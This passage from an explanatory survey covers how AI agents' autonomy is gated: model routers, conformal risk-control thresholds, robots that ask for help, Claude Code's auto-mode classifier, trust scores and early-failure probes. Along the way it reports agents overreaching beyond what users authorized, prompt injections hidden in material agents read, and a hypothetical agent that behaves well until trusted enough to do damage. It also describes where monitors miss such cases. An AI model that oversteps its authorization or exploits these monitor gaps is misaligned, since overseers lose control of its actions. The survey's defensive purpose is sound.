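| Information available to the router | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
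|---|---|---|---|
| General descriptions of the two systems | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Similar stored questions | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Similar stored questions and written rules | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Retrieval alone helped GPT-5 greatly but made the other two models worse. The written rules recovered some or all of the loss. (The paper's main results list a higher score, 0.61, for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the full method.)

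BoundaryRouter saved time compared with sending every question to the agent. On the new questions, the language model alone got 64% right in an average of 5 seconds, the agent got 87% in 232 seconds, and BoundaryRouter got 77% in 92 seconds. Choosing questions for the agent at random, with the same average time, would have got about 73%. But routing by source alone, with GAIA tasks going to the agent and MMLU questions to the language model, would have got about 79%, though in 138 seconds.

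RouteBench can't test whether a router can identify tasks where it should use neither the agent nor the language model. If both get a question wrong, RouteBench counts the agent as the correct choice, because the agent has a better chance of recovering. The agent failed on a third of the new GAIA tasks, and sending it those tasks counts as correct unless the language model got them right.

### How much comes from the kind of task

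The source-only rule did well partly because GAIA and MMLU are very different kinds of work. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (Lee, 2026) measured how much of routing's possible benefit comes from such differences. Lee gave 14 models the same 294 questions twice, covering seven types of task, including mathematics, coding and tool use, in Korean, English and Hindi.

Of the 294 questions, Claude Opus 5, the best single model, got 245 right both times. For another 29, at least one other model was right both times, so a perfect router could gain those. No model got the remaining 20 right both times, so routing couldn't help with them. Assigning one fixed model to each type of task gained 21 of the 29, and choosing separately for each language gained two more. That left six questions that a router could gain only by using other information.

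Lee chose the best model for each type using the same questions that measured the gain, which inflates the result. Each type of task also came from a single source, so some of the gain may reflect the source instead of the task. But *LLMRouterBench* (2026), a much larger benchmark, found that leading routers scored close to one another and to a rule that gives each dataset its best model. When only one model could answer a question, the routers often failed to choose it. Torti and colleagues also achieved most of the benefit of nearest neighbours with a lookup table by family and topic.

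Repeating Lee's test with identical settings switched 5.4% of model-question pairs between right and wrong. The six remaining questions are only 2% of the total, so a router that gained a few of them might have done so by chance. An operator who promotes an agent after one successful trial per task faces the same uncertainty.

### Routers that stop looking at the request

If routers mostly learn which kinds of task suit which model, they may have little basis for choosing a model when the kind is new. Garg and Sagtani (2026) give an extreme example in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*. They trained three routers on 12,000 general instructions to choose the cheapest of four Gemma 4 models that would answer each one fully. The smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of the training instructions, and all three routers learned to choose it almost every time.

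This gave them about 79% accuracy on familiar instructions, though they had learned nothing useful about the requests. Replacing the description of each request with random numbers gave the same accuracy. Garg and Sagtani count 621 errors in which the router sent a hard query to too small a model, and one in the other direction. A total of 622 errors matches 79% accuracy on the 3,000 familiar test instructions, so the errors were one-sided even before the tasks changed.

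On medical exam questions, the router's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 39.2%. It chose models much as before, but the smallest model was no longer usually good enough. That model got 42.9% of the medical questions right, while the largest got 83.3%. For a question about which supplement to give a five-day-old breastfed boy, the router chose the smallest model, which answered with rickets, the disease the supplement prevents. Two larger models answered correctly.

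A gate trained on a mostly clean record could fail in the same way. If an agent succeeded on 97% of its past tasks, a gate that always let it act alone would be 97% accurate and catch no failures. Giving rare cases more weight in training can help. After this change, Garg and Sagtani's router chose the largest model for 54.8% of the queries that needed it, up from none. Its overall accuracy fell to 41.6% because it also sent many easy queries to larger models. A company might accept many unnecessary checks on refunds to catch more forgeries, but overall accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight.

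*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) found that routers meant to improve safety, by sending each request to the model least likely to produce a harmful response, can also end up using only one model. When the researchers split one set of harmful requests at random, so that every category could appear in training, the router chose between models and did better on average than always using any one of them. When they held out whole categories from training, the router sent all the new requests to a single model in almost every test.

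The reason is a setting that limits how far the router's predictions for a request can differ from each model's average. Tuning on the training data usually set this limit to zero, leaving only the averages. The median difference between the router and a fixed model chosen from the same training data was then zero.

Bhatti and Vaddina also show that the choice of baseline can change whether a router appears to beat a single model. With two models to choose from, the router had an average harm rate of 22.3%. Choosing the better model from the training data gave a rate of 23.0%, while choosing it from the test results gave 18.7%. Only the first comparison is fair, because test results aren't available when the model has to be chosen. The fixed model in Perifanis and colleagues' test on new datasets had a similar advantage.

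In another test, attackers tried to mislead agents through the information their tools returned. Even a perfect router that chose a model before work began would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points, partly because one model was already almost harmless. When its pool contains such a model, a router can rely on averages with little added harm. Relying on averages is more dangerous for a gate, because it would apply the average failure rate for invoices to a refund.

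### Reading a model's internal activations

The text of a request may contain too little information about how hard the request is. Torti and colleagues got better results on new kinds of task from a language model's hidden states than from text embeddings, and Varshney and colleagues built a router on similar signals. For each question, a small network takes activations from an upper layer of an openly available model and predicts each candidate model's chance of success. The openly available model doesn't have to be one of the candidates, so the method also works for commercial models whose internal states are inaccessible.

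On questions like those in training, the predictions had an average AUROC of 0.856 for a pool of 11 leading models, compared with 0.804 for the best router that used only text. Choosing the model with the highest predicted success raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points over the best single model, which scored 65.4%. In a pool where all the models got more than half of the questions right, the gain was only 1.2 points.

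Varshney and colleagues then tested the routers under two kinds of shift. In the milder one, they trained on science and technical questions and tested on humanities and social science questions from the same benchmark. In the harder one, they left Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, out of training and tested on it. The table compares the accuracy of the models the routers chose after this restricted training with the accuracy after training on the full mixture.

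| Router | Humanities: science training only | Humanities: full training | Hardest benchmark: left out of training | Hardest benchmark: full training | AUROC on the benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activations | 88.2% | 88.9% | 32.9% | 44.3% | 0.637 |
| Best text network on familiar questions | 87.2% | 88.5% | 30.9% | 42.9% | 0.548 |
| Nearest neighbours | 85.4% | 85.8% | 23.4% | 29.8% | 0.542 |
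| Graph of questions and models | 85.6% | 91.3% | 32.9% | 50.0% | 0.548 |

The activation router lost only 0.7 points when the subject was new, but 11.4 when the hardest benchmark was new. Nearest-neighbour routing lost less in both tests, though it started from a lower accuracy. The graph-based router was the most accurate in both tests after full training, but lost the most of the four without full training. An operator who compared these routers only on familiar work would therefore have picked the one whose accuracy dropped most on new work.

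The last column is the most useful for a gate because it measures how well a router predicts whether a given model will succeed. The activation router's lead in that column is a real advantage on new work, but its AUROC is only 0.64, so a gate using it would still confuse many failures with successes. An operator could escalate a task whenever every model's predicted chance of success was too low, but would first need outcomes from the new work to check that the predictions were calibrated.

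## Can the threshold for acting alone carry a statistical guarantee?

Once a router or detector has scored each task, someone has to decide which scores are good enough for the agent to act alone. Treating the score as a probability goes wrong if the score is overconfident. *Conformal risk control* instead sets the threshold from the outcomes of past cases, and keeps the average loss under a limit the operator chooses, however poor the score is. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) developed the method from *conformal prediction*, an older technique that returns a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of including the right one.

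### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a program gives every action that an agent proposes a risk score between 0 and 1. The operator takes past actions that the program never trained on and finds out which of them would have done harm. At a threshold of τ, the gate would have let through every action with a score of τ or less. The operator raises τ as far as possible while keeping:

(harmful actions let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

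Here n is the number of past actions and α is the limit. With 1,075 past actions and a limit of 5%, the numerator can be at most 0.05 × 1,076 = 53.8. The measured loss can therefore be at most 52.8 / 1,075, or about 4.9%, which allows 52 harmful actions. If thresholds of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.96 would have let through 45, 52 and 55 harmful actions, the operator chooses 0.95 from the three.

The added 1 stands for the new action. If the operator knew its outcome, they could choose a threshold at which the average loss over all 1,076 actions was at most 5%. The new action's expected loss would then also be at most 5%, provided it was equally likely to be any of the 1,076. Because the operator doesn't know the outcome, the formula counts the new action as a harmful one that gets through, which is the worst case. This can only make the threshold stricter, and a stricter threshold never lets through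 more harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail badly for losses that can increase as the threshold gets stricter.

### What the limit covers

The guarantee's 5% is an average over new actions and, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, over the samples of past actions that the operator might have drawn. A particular action can therefore have more than a 5% chance of doing harm. An unlucky sample gives a threshold that is too lenient. With 1,075 independent actions and finely graded scores, the true rate would typically lie between about 4.3% and 5.6%, and it would exceed 5% for a little under half of the possible samples.

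The average also includes the actions that the gate escalates. If a gate lets through only 10% of actions, half of those could be harmful and the overall rate would still be 5%. An operator weighing the harm of a mistake against the effort of a check needs the rate among the actions the agent takes alone, which is the overall rate divided by coverage.

This average, like the 1% limit from the invoice record, can hide a rare danger. If one refund request in 100 is forged, a gate with a 5% limit could meet its guarantee without stopping any of the forgeries.

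### CORA, a gate for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to agents that operate phone apps. A program called the Guardian scores the risk of each proposed tap or text, given the user's goal and the screen. Actions that score above the threshold go to a second program, the Diagnostician, which recommends asking the user to confirm, having the agent reconsider, or stopping. The researchers compared the calibrated threshold with fixed ones on 1,075 actions, with a 5% limit.

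| Threshold | Actions executed | Harmful actions executed, as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 85.8% | 0.56% |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 89.0% | 1.86% |
| Calibrated (0.952) | 90.0% | 2.42% |

Feng and colleagues prefer the calibrated threshold because it gave the highest coverage within the limit. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.952 let through 45 more actions, 20 of them harmful. Conformal risk control uses as much of the permitted harm as it can, so an operator who could tolerate at most 5% harm but would much prefer less should set a lower limit.

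The 2.42% is lower than the theory suggests. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the average loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1), here about 4.8%, when cases are independent and the loss doesn't jump at particular thresholds. This may be because the Guardian's scores bunched together near the top, so that the next step up would have exceeded the limit. The paper also describes the 1,075 actions as both a calibration pool and a holdout set, so it's unclear whether they were used to choose the threshold. If they were, the 2.42% isn't an independent test result.

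In a separate test of the Diagnostician, harm at the same threshold was 5.67%, over the limit, and coverage was 93.3%. Harm probably exceeded the limit because the Diagnostician released some actions that the Guardian had rejected. The calibration included only the Guardian's decisions, so its guarantee didn't apply to those actions.

Feng and colleagues tested CORA on 150 harmful tasks that people had written independently of the training and calibration data. Harmful actions executed under CORA made up 4.37% of all steps, which is within the limit, and 5.34% of executed steps. Without the gate, AutoGLM, the agent that CORA supervises, had a lower rate of 3.58%, but it carried out only 44% of steps, compared with 80% under CORA. The result is encouraging, but the theory didn't guarantee it, because these tasks came from a different source than the calibration data. The researchers also describe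 tests on apps, visual themes and languages left out of calibration, but report no results.

### Robots that ask for help

The idea of calibrating when an agent should ask for help came to language-model planners through robotics. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built KnowNo, which they believed was the first system to use conformal prediction for planning with language models. Given an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave", a language model proposes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and KnowNo drops every option below a calibrated cut-off. If one option is left, the robot acts, and otherwise it asks a person to choose.

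To set the cut-off, the researchers labelled the right option in 400 scenarios. For an 85% target, the cut-off is roughly the probability that the model met or exceeded for the right option in 85% of them. If the cut-off is 20% and the model gives the plastic bowl 55% and the metal bowl 35%, both are above it, so the robot asks. The researchers set the cut-off slightly lower so that the target would hold for 99% of the samples of 400 scenarios they might have drawn, not only on average.

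A robot's choices affect what it sees next, so KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks. It scores each task by the lowest probability that the right option received at any step. With a target of 75%, a real robot arm sorting toy food succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But it asked for help in 92% of trials, so it finished only four on its own. The guarantee covers the robot and the person together, and it assumes that the person always answers correctly.

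With a conformal gate, a worse score mainly makes the system escalate more often. Replacing the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options in certain positions, didn't break the guarantee. In a kitchen task, the system still reached its 85% target for planning but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, also calibrated on complete runs, using simulated robot arms that consult a memory of expert demonstrations. The robots ask an expert for the next action when a learned estimate of uncertainty is too high. Since changing the threshold changes the situations a robot meets later, the researchers couldn't use runs at one threshold to work out how another would have performed. They ran every calibration task from start to finish at every candidate threshold,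 then tested whether the number of failures was too low to be explained by luck. With 100 runs and a 20% limit on failures, a threshold with 13 or fewer failures would pass at 95% confidence. An operator who tried ten thresholds would have to allow for ten chances of a lucky pass, which would lower the maximum to nine failures.

The robots met their targets in 11 of 12 settings and missed the other by 1.1 percentage points. The comparison of scores is more relevant to task similarity. One version asked for help when the camera image was too far from the nearest demonstrations:

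| When the robot asks | Average success | Share of decisions passed to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62.8% | 0% |
| At random | 65.5% | 49.0% |
| When the scene looks unfamiliar | 68.1% | 59.6% |
| When learned uncertainty is high | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The robot asked for help more often and succeeded less often when it relied on visual similarity than when it used a score trained to predict how far its action would be from the expert's. Adding expert corrections to the memory changed the robot's behaviour, so Liu and colleagues recalibrated on new runs after every update.

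### Medical findings

*CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each of 14 findings on chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. A gate uses these thresholds to accept or escalate the prediction for each finding, with a 5% limit on predictions that are both accepted and wrong. On new images from the same collection, 13 of the 14 findings stayed within the limit, with 91.3% coverage. Accepted errors averaged 3.9%, compared with 9.2% when the system accepted every prediction. Four findings had error rates below 5% even when every prediction was accepted, so the gate escalated almost none of their cases.

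One input to the risk score was a Mahalanobis distance that measured how unusual an image was. Removing it and retraining lowered coverage by only 1.3 points, while removing the predicted probability of disease lowered it by 6.2 points. Distance from the record evidently helped a little, but most of the useful information came from the other inputs.

The gate did less well when Li and colleagues attached it to MedRAX, an agent that reads X-rays, and used its classifier. Only seven of the 14 findings met the limit, though this test used a tenth of the images and so was less precise. On a second collection, nine of 12 findings met it, but the researchers had recalibrated on 2,000 images from that collection. The result therefore doesn't show whether a threshold set on one hospital's images would work on another's.

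### Exchangeability is a similarity assumption

The proof of the guarantee assumed that the new action was equally likely to be any of the 1,076. Statisticians call this *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the past and new cases would not change their statistics. For a gate, it means that the new task differs from the recorded ones only by chance in anything that affects its score or outcome. Whether this holds is again a question of task similarity, which the formula does not check.

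The invoice record has 300 successes and no failures, so the fraction is 1/301, or 0.33%, at every threshold. That is well below the 2.5% limit for invoices, so the method selects the most permissive threshold and lets the agent act alone on everything. As with the 3/n rule, the formula can't determine whether the refund belongs with the invoices, so the company has to decide that itself.

For a $40,000 refund, where the limit is 1 in 8,000, the company would need at least 7,999 past cases without a failure. This is about a third of the 24,000 refunds in the earlier calculation, because a conformal limit holds on average, whereas the earlier limit holds with 95% confidence.

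Exchangeability can fail even when the kind of task stays the same. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states the condition for a fixed model, and *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) warns that updating the agent after calibration breaks it. The second paper also excludes cases that an adversary chooses after seeing the calibration data. A thief who has learned which requests the company pays without checking is in much the same position as that adversary.

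Experiments confirm that the limit can fail when the mix of tasks changes. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reports tests on streams of school mathematics questions, reordered so that the difficulty changed over time. In two of these streams, ordinary conformal risk control exceeded a 5% error limit in all ten runs, with error rates of 5.4% and 14.6%.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) has the most relevant test for agents that use software tools. The researchers set thresholds on three collections of tools and applied them to a fourth, with a 2% limit on violations. A single conformal threshold met the limit in 12 of 24 conditions, while an ordinary fixed threshold met it in 14. Setting a separate threshold for each role that a field plays in a tool call raised these figures to 24 with conformal calibration and 19 without it. Conformal calibration therefore helped under this shift only after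 the researchers divided the cases by role. A 2% limit then requires at least 49 past cases in each role, and with exactly 49, the threshold must block every violation among them.

### Reweighting the record

Under covariate shift, where only the mix of tasks changes, the operator can repair the calculation by giving each past case a weight:

w = share of such tasks in the new work / share of such tasks in the record

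The condition for the threshold becomes:

(total weight of failures let through + weight of the new task) / (total weight of past cases + weight of the new task) ≤ α

When nothing has changed, every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to the original. Suppose a record of 1,000 invoices contains 950 clean PDFs and 50 phone photographs, and the agent got five of each wrong. Without weights, letting the agent handle everything gives 11/1,001, or 1.1%, which is within a 2.5% limit. Now suppose photographs rise from 5% of the work to half. Each recorded photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each PDF gets 0.5/0.95 = 0.53. The total weight is still 1,000, but the ten failures have a combined weight of 52.6. For a new photograph, the fraction is 62.6/1,010, or 6.2%, which is over the limit.

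The gate therefore has to be stricter. The fraction for a new photograph falls to 2.2%, which is low enough, if the threshold would have stopped four of the five failed photographs, but it is 3.2% if the threshold would have stopped only three. The 50 photographs now carry half the total weight, so by a standard measure the 1,000 cases provide only about as much information as 190 equally weighted ones.

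An operator rarely knows the weights exactly. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), which introduced this kind of reweighting for conformal prediction, shows how to estimate them from new tasks whose outcomes are still unknown. But its demonstration used data with only a few features, and a screen or a long instruction has far more. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the guarantee requires both accurate weights and a pure covariate shift.

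The weights are easier to obtain when the agent changes and the tasks don't. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the record of an agent known to be safe to decide how far a newly trained version may depart from it. Both versions assign a probability to each action, so the operator can calculate the weights directly. If the old version had a 10% chance of making a past payment and the new version would have a 30% chance, that payment gets a weight of 3. The method caps how much more likely the new version may be than the old one to take any action, and uses the reweighted record to choose the cap. It could help a company carry over part of a record after a model update, provided the agent's surroundings stay the same.

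### A task with no counterpart

The record contains no refunds, so the refund's weight would be the share of refunds in the new work divided by zero. As a new task's weight grows, the fraction in the formula approaches 1, and eventually no threshold meets the limit. In that case, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the most cautious setting, which for a gate means escalating the task.

A few recorded refunds would change this quickly. Suppose refunds make up 10% of the new work, and the record has 1,000 successes, one of them on a refund. A refund then has a weight of 100, and the fraction for a new one is 100/1,100, or 9.1%, so the gate escalates it. If four of the 1,000 successes were on refunds, the fraction would be 2.4% and the agent could act alone. Four successes are little evidence of how reliably the agent handles refunds, but the 2.5% limit applies to the average over all the agent's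 work, so it would still hold if a quarter of the refunds failed and everything else went right.

Escalation also depends on whether the operator's task descriptions distinguish the refund from earlier tasks. If the weights depend only on file format, a refund request that arrives as a PDF gets the same weight as any other PDF.

Capping the weights, a common practical adjustment, can remove the protection even when the description is right. CORA's weighted version estimates how often each app appears and caps the weights to keep the calculation stable. Feng and colleagues report no separate results for this version and don't claim that it restores the full guarantee. If the payment company had 1,000 successful invoices and capped the weights at 10, the fraction for its first refund would be about 10/910, or 1.1%, and the gate would let the agent pay.

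## How well have these methods worked as gates on agent permissions?

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has one of the best-documented permission systems in use. In its *auto mode*, a program reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the program decides based on how much damage an action could do and whether the user authorized it. Unlike most of the gates described so far, it doesn't use the agent's success rate on similar tasks.

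### What auto mode checks

Fixed rules allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and edits inside the current project, which the user can review later. Most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside services, go to a language model that acts as a classifier. It has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as permanently deleting data, sending it to an unfamiliar service or switching off security logs.

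The classifier uses a narrow definition of authorization. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the user never said which job. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the output of earlier commands, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

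Suppose a clerk asks an agent with this kind of gate to refund a supplier, and the agent takes the new account number from the supplier's email. The gate would probably block the payment because the clerk never provided that number. If the clerk had copied the number from the email into the request, the gate would probably allow the payment, even if a thief had written the email.

The classifier first runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, then uses step-by-step reasoning to recheck any action it flagged. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The quick check alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second check cut this to 0.4%. But the second check also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what employees had wanted.

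With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. If 20 of 10,000 actions went too far, the classifier would block about 17 of them and about 40 harmless ones, so most of its blocks would be mistakes.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence as consent. Sometimes it made a mistake about similarity, extending the user's approval of one action to a later action in the same session that only resembled it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that was worth the side effects.

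### Comparison with human reviewers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

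The testers had none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting a live database. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the 89% may not hold for borderline cases. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for this study, which matters because a gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Still, the gap is too large to dismiss, and the testers' decline over a session is consistent with ordinary use, where people approve 97% of permission requests.

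A gate that escalates to a person prevents only the failures that person catches. The earlier example, in which a detector caught about seven failures, assumed that the reviewer would stop all seven. A reviewer who caught failures at the same rate as these testers would stop about one. Frequent false alarms could make this worse by tiring the reviewer.

Anthropic also used a model to grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode were graded as involving serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so differences in the users or their work may explain some of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

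### Saved approvals in other products

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI, let users approve an action once or save the approval for a session or longer. Their account mentions no gate based on an agent's success rate. They also cite a comparison of five commercial agents that found limited transparency about permission decisions, so a vendor could be using success rates without disclosing it.

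A saved approval is the closest thing to a track record in these products, but it only records that a person gave permission, not whether the work turned out well. It can also apply far too widely, since a rule that allows every Python command covers both a script that formats a table and one that deletes a database. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that allowed some shell commands. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules.

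Asking people to write more careful rules may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that people wrote in advance stopped less overreach than approving actions one by one or having a model review them. People also explicitly approved most overreaching actions as they came up.

Codex has a similar automatic mode called Auto-review. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, outside researchers hid malicious instructions in material that agents read, and ran each of 72 attacks ten times. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.8% of the time under Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so there were very few successful attacks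 for it to prevent.

### How people decide what to allow

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Most judged requests by their scope and risk. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than to grant other permissions, and 81.3% were more willing to grant access when it had clear limits. About two-thirds (67.3%) were less willing to allow an action that didn't match the task they had set, and 57.0% were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker from experience or reputation.

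Familiarity also made people less attentive. About a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a similar share said they watched an agent less closely after it had worked reliably several times. One interviewee stopped caring once the requests started to look similar. This habit would make people more likely to approve a forged invoice in a familiar template. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline.

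These are self-reports from volunteers, who may overestimate how careful they are. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, which seems inconsistent with how few dangerous commands the paid testers caught, though the testers were a different group.

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers where they did and didn't want AI to act. In 74% of their answers, developers would let AI do no more than produce work that a person had to approve before it took effect. They accepted more autonomy for testing and code review than for writing code, and less for design, planning and mentoring. They were less willing to give up decisions on work they identified with, however well an AI might do it.

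The developers Choudhuri and colleagues studied were somewhat more willing to give up decisions on demanding tasks, which may also be the tasks where an agent is most likely to fail. The study can't test this because the researchers deliberately asked only what AI should do, not what it can do. The factors they measured explained only about 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers accepted. Adding stable differences between individual developers raised this to 49%, so a gate trained on one developer's preferences might suit a colleague badly.

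Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from what they have seen an AI do to something new. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. When they paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate. When people did change their estimates, a small language model could partly predict the changes from the text of the two questions.

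But a model's abilities may not follow the same pattern. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while a better one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. Because the same user assumes the second model can do all mathematics and gives it equal amounts of all three, the better model does worse, getting a third of the answers wrong.

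Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because short interactions made people overconfident. This result combines the models' answers with a statistical model of how people generalize, and no one in the study actually delegated work to the models. Participants also saw only one answer, while the payment company has seen 300 clean invoices, so its staff could be even more confident about the refund.

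### Trust scores that change permissions

Some research prototypes try to make this judgement automatic. *AGENTCAP* starts each agent with a trust score *t* of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates it as follows:

after a normal outcome: t + 0.01(1 − t)

after an anomaly, such as a blocked request: 0.7t

Three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses permission to make changes after the second anomaly and all its permissions after the third. In the sample banking policy, sending money requires a score of at least 0.8, so a new agent that triggered one anomaly would need 79 normal outcomes before it could send money again.

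After 300 clean invoices, the payment agent's score would be 0.99, easily enough to pass the trust check for a refund, because the score doesn't depend on what kind of work earned it. But a separate rule would probably stop the refund. The banking policy accepts a recipient only if a trusted source supports it, such as the user's own instructions, so an account number that appears only in an incoming email would fail.

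The researchers tested the trust rule with 23 combinations of settings. Depending on the settings, the rule shut an agent out after between one and ten anomalies, and it never blocked the one legitimate request in each trial. These trials show how the formula behaves, but not whether agents with low scores are more likely to fail. The whole system did well against attacks that tried to hijack agents. On one benchmark, it reduced the success rate of attacks against GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell by 7.2 percentage points. Those tests didn't isolate the trust score, so its contribution is unknown.

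*Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) addresses the agent that behaves well until it has earned enough trust to do damage. The method gives each agent five trust scores, including ones for factual reliability, behaviour and keeping to its role. A low score for factual reliability lowers the others, and the overall score stays close to the lowest of the five. Failures can also count for more than successes. If each failure counts as much as three successes, an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at a score of 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75.

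In one simulation, an agent stayed agreeable while the share of factual checks it passed fell from about 90% to 30%. The system withdrew the agent's high-risk permission after an average of 3.1 steps. The simulation drew each pass or failure at random and didn't test a real AI agent. The result also assumes that checks reveal errors fairly promptly. If an agent sends a refund to a thief, nobody may find out until the real supplier complains, and by then the agent could have sent several more.

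*Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) uses task similarity directly. Gu used text embeddings to sort prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers, into 30 clusters. Each model gets a win rate for each cluster, which a user could consult before choosing a model. A high rate of ties in a cluster would trigger extra safeguards, such as having a second model check the work.

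The clusters improved predictions very little. A formula that predicted the result of each comparison was right 54.1% of the time without them and 54.8% with them. They helped slightly more in predicting prompt difficulty, reducing mean squared error by about 4%. Both results come from people's opinions of single answers, and Gu didn't test the delegation method itself.

### Checking again after the task begins

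A gate that checks only the instruction can miss a task that changes along the way. The payment agent might start on a routine invoice, find that the bank has rejected the payment, and then read an email with new account details. By then it is doing something outside its record, although the instruction hasn't changed.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) examines when runs go wrong, using 47 failed attempts at coding tasks that the agent solved on some other attempts. It places the decisive step a median of 28% of the way through the run. Four runs were lost within five steps, and no run was lost only at the last step. Seven runs showed no explicit sign of failure after the agent's first edit, so a monitor that waited for error messages would have missed them.

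An agent's internal state may show that a task is going wrong before its behaviour does. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on that state to predict, after each of the first six rounds of a task, whether the task would fail. The system stopped the run if the predicted risk crossed a threshold. They tested three small language models in a text-based crafting game and a simulated online shop, with 800 runs for each model in each environment.

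With thresholds set to keep 90% of the runs that would have succeeded, early stopping saved up to 60% of the text generated in the game and 55% in the shop. For one model in the shop, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third. With the target raised to keeping 95% of successes, the probe saved 42% of the text for the same model, while a monitor that used only visible behaviour saved 10%.

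Repeated checks also create more chances to stop a good run. If two checks each pass 98% of successful runs but reject different ones, only 96% pass both. Ruan and colleagues therefore chose the thresholds for all six checks together and showed how to certify the result on separate runs. It takes at least 299 successful runs to certify with 95% confidence that the system keeps 99% of successes. The invoice agent has that many, but it has no failures to train the probes on.

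The guarantee also covers the wrong error for a payment gate, because it limits how many good runs the system stops but not how many bad ones get through. That suits a system meant to save computing costs, but a company worried about forged refunds would have to calibrate on failures instead, and it would need many of them. Ruan and colleagues kept test tasks separate from training tasks but didn't hold out whole categories, and they say that a shift in the tasks would require new labelled data.

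Monitors like this can also look better than they are if they mainly recognize difficult tasks. That is useful, but an operator would rather do it before the work starts. To check whether a monitor does more, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), which stops and restarts coding agents, includes such pairs in its training. It reduced the text processed by 15% to 20% while stopping 5% of good runs.

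Restarting works for code in a test environment, but it can't recover a payment. A gate on refunds therefore has to check immediately before the agent sends the money, using all the information the agent has gathered by then. GEM and CORA work step by step, and either could in principle run at that point.

### A familiar task in different surroundings

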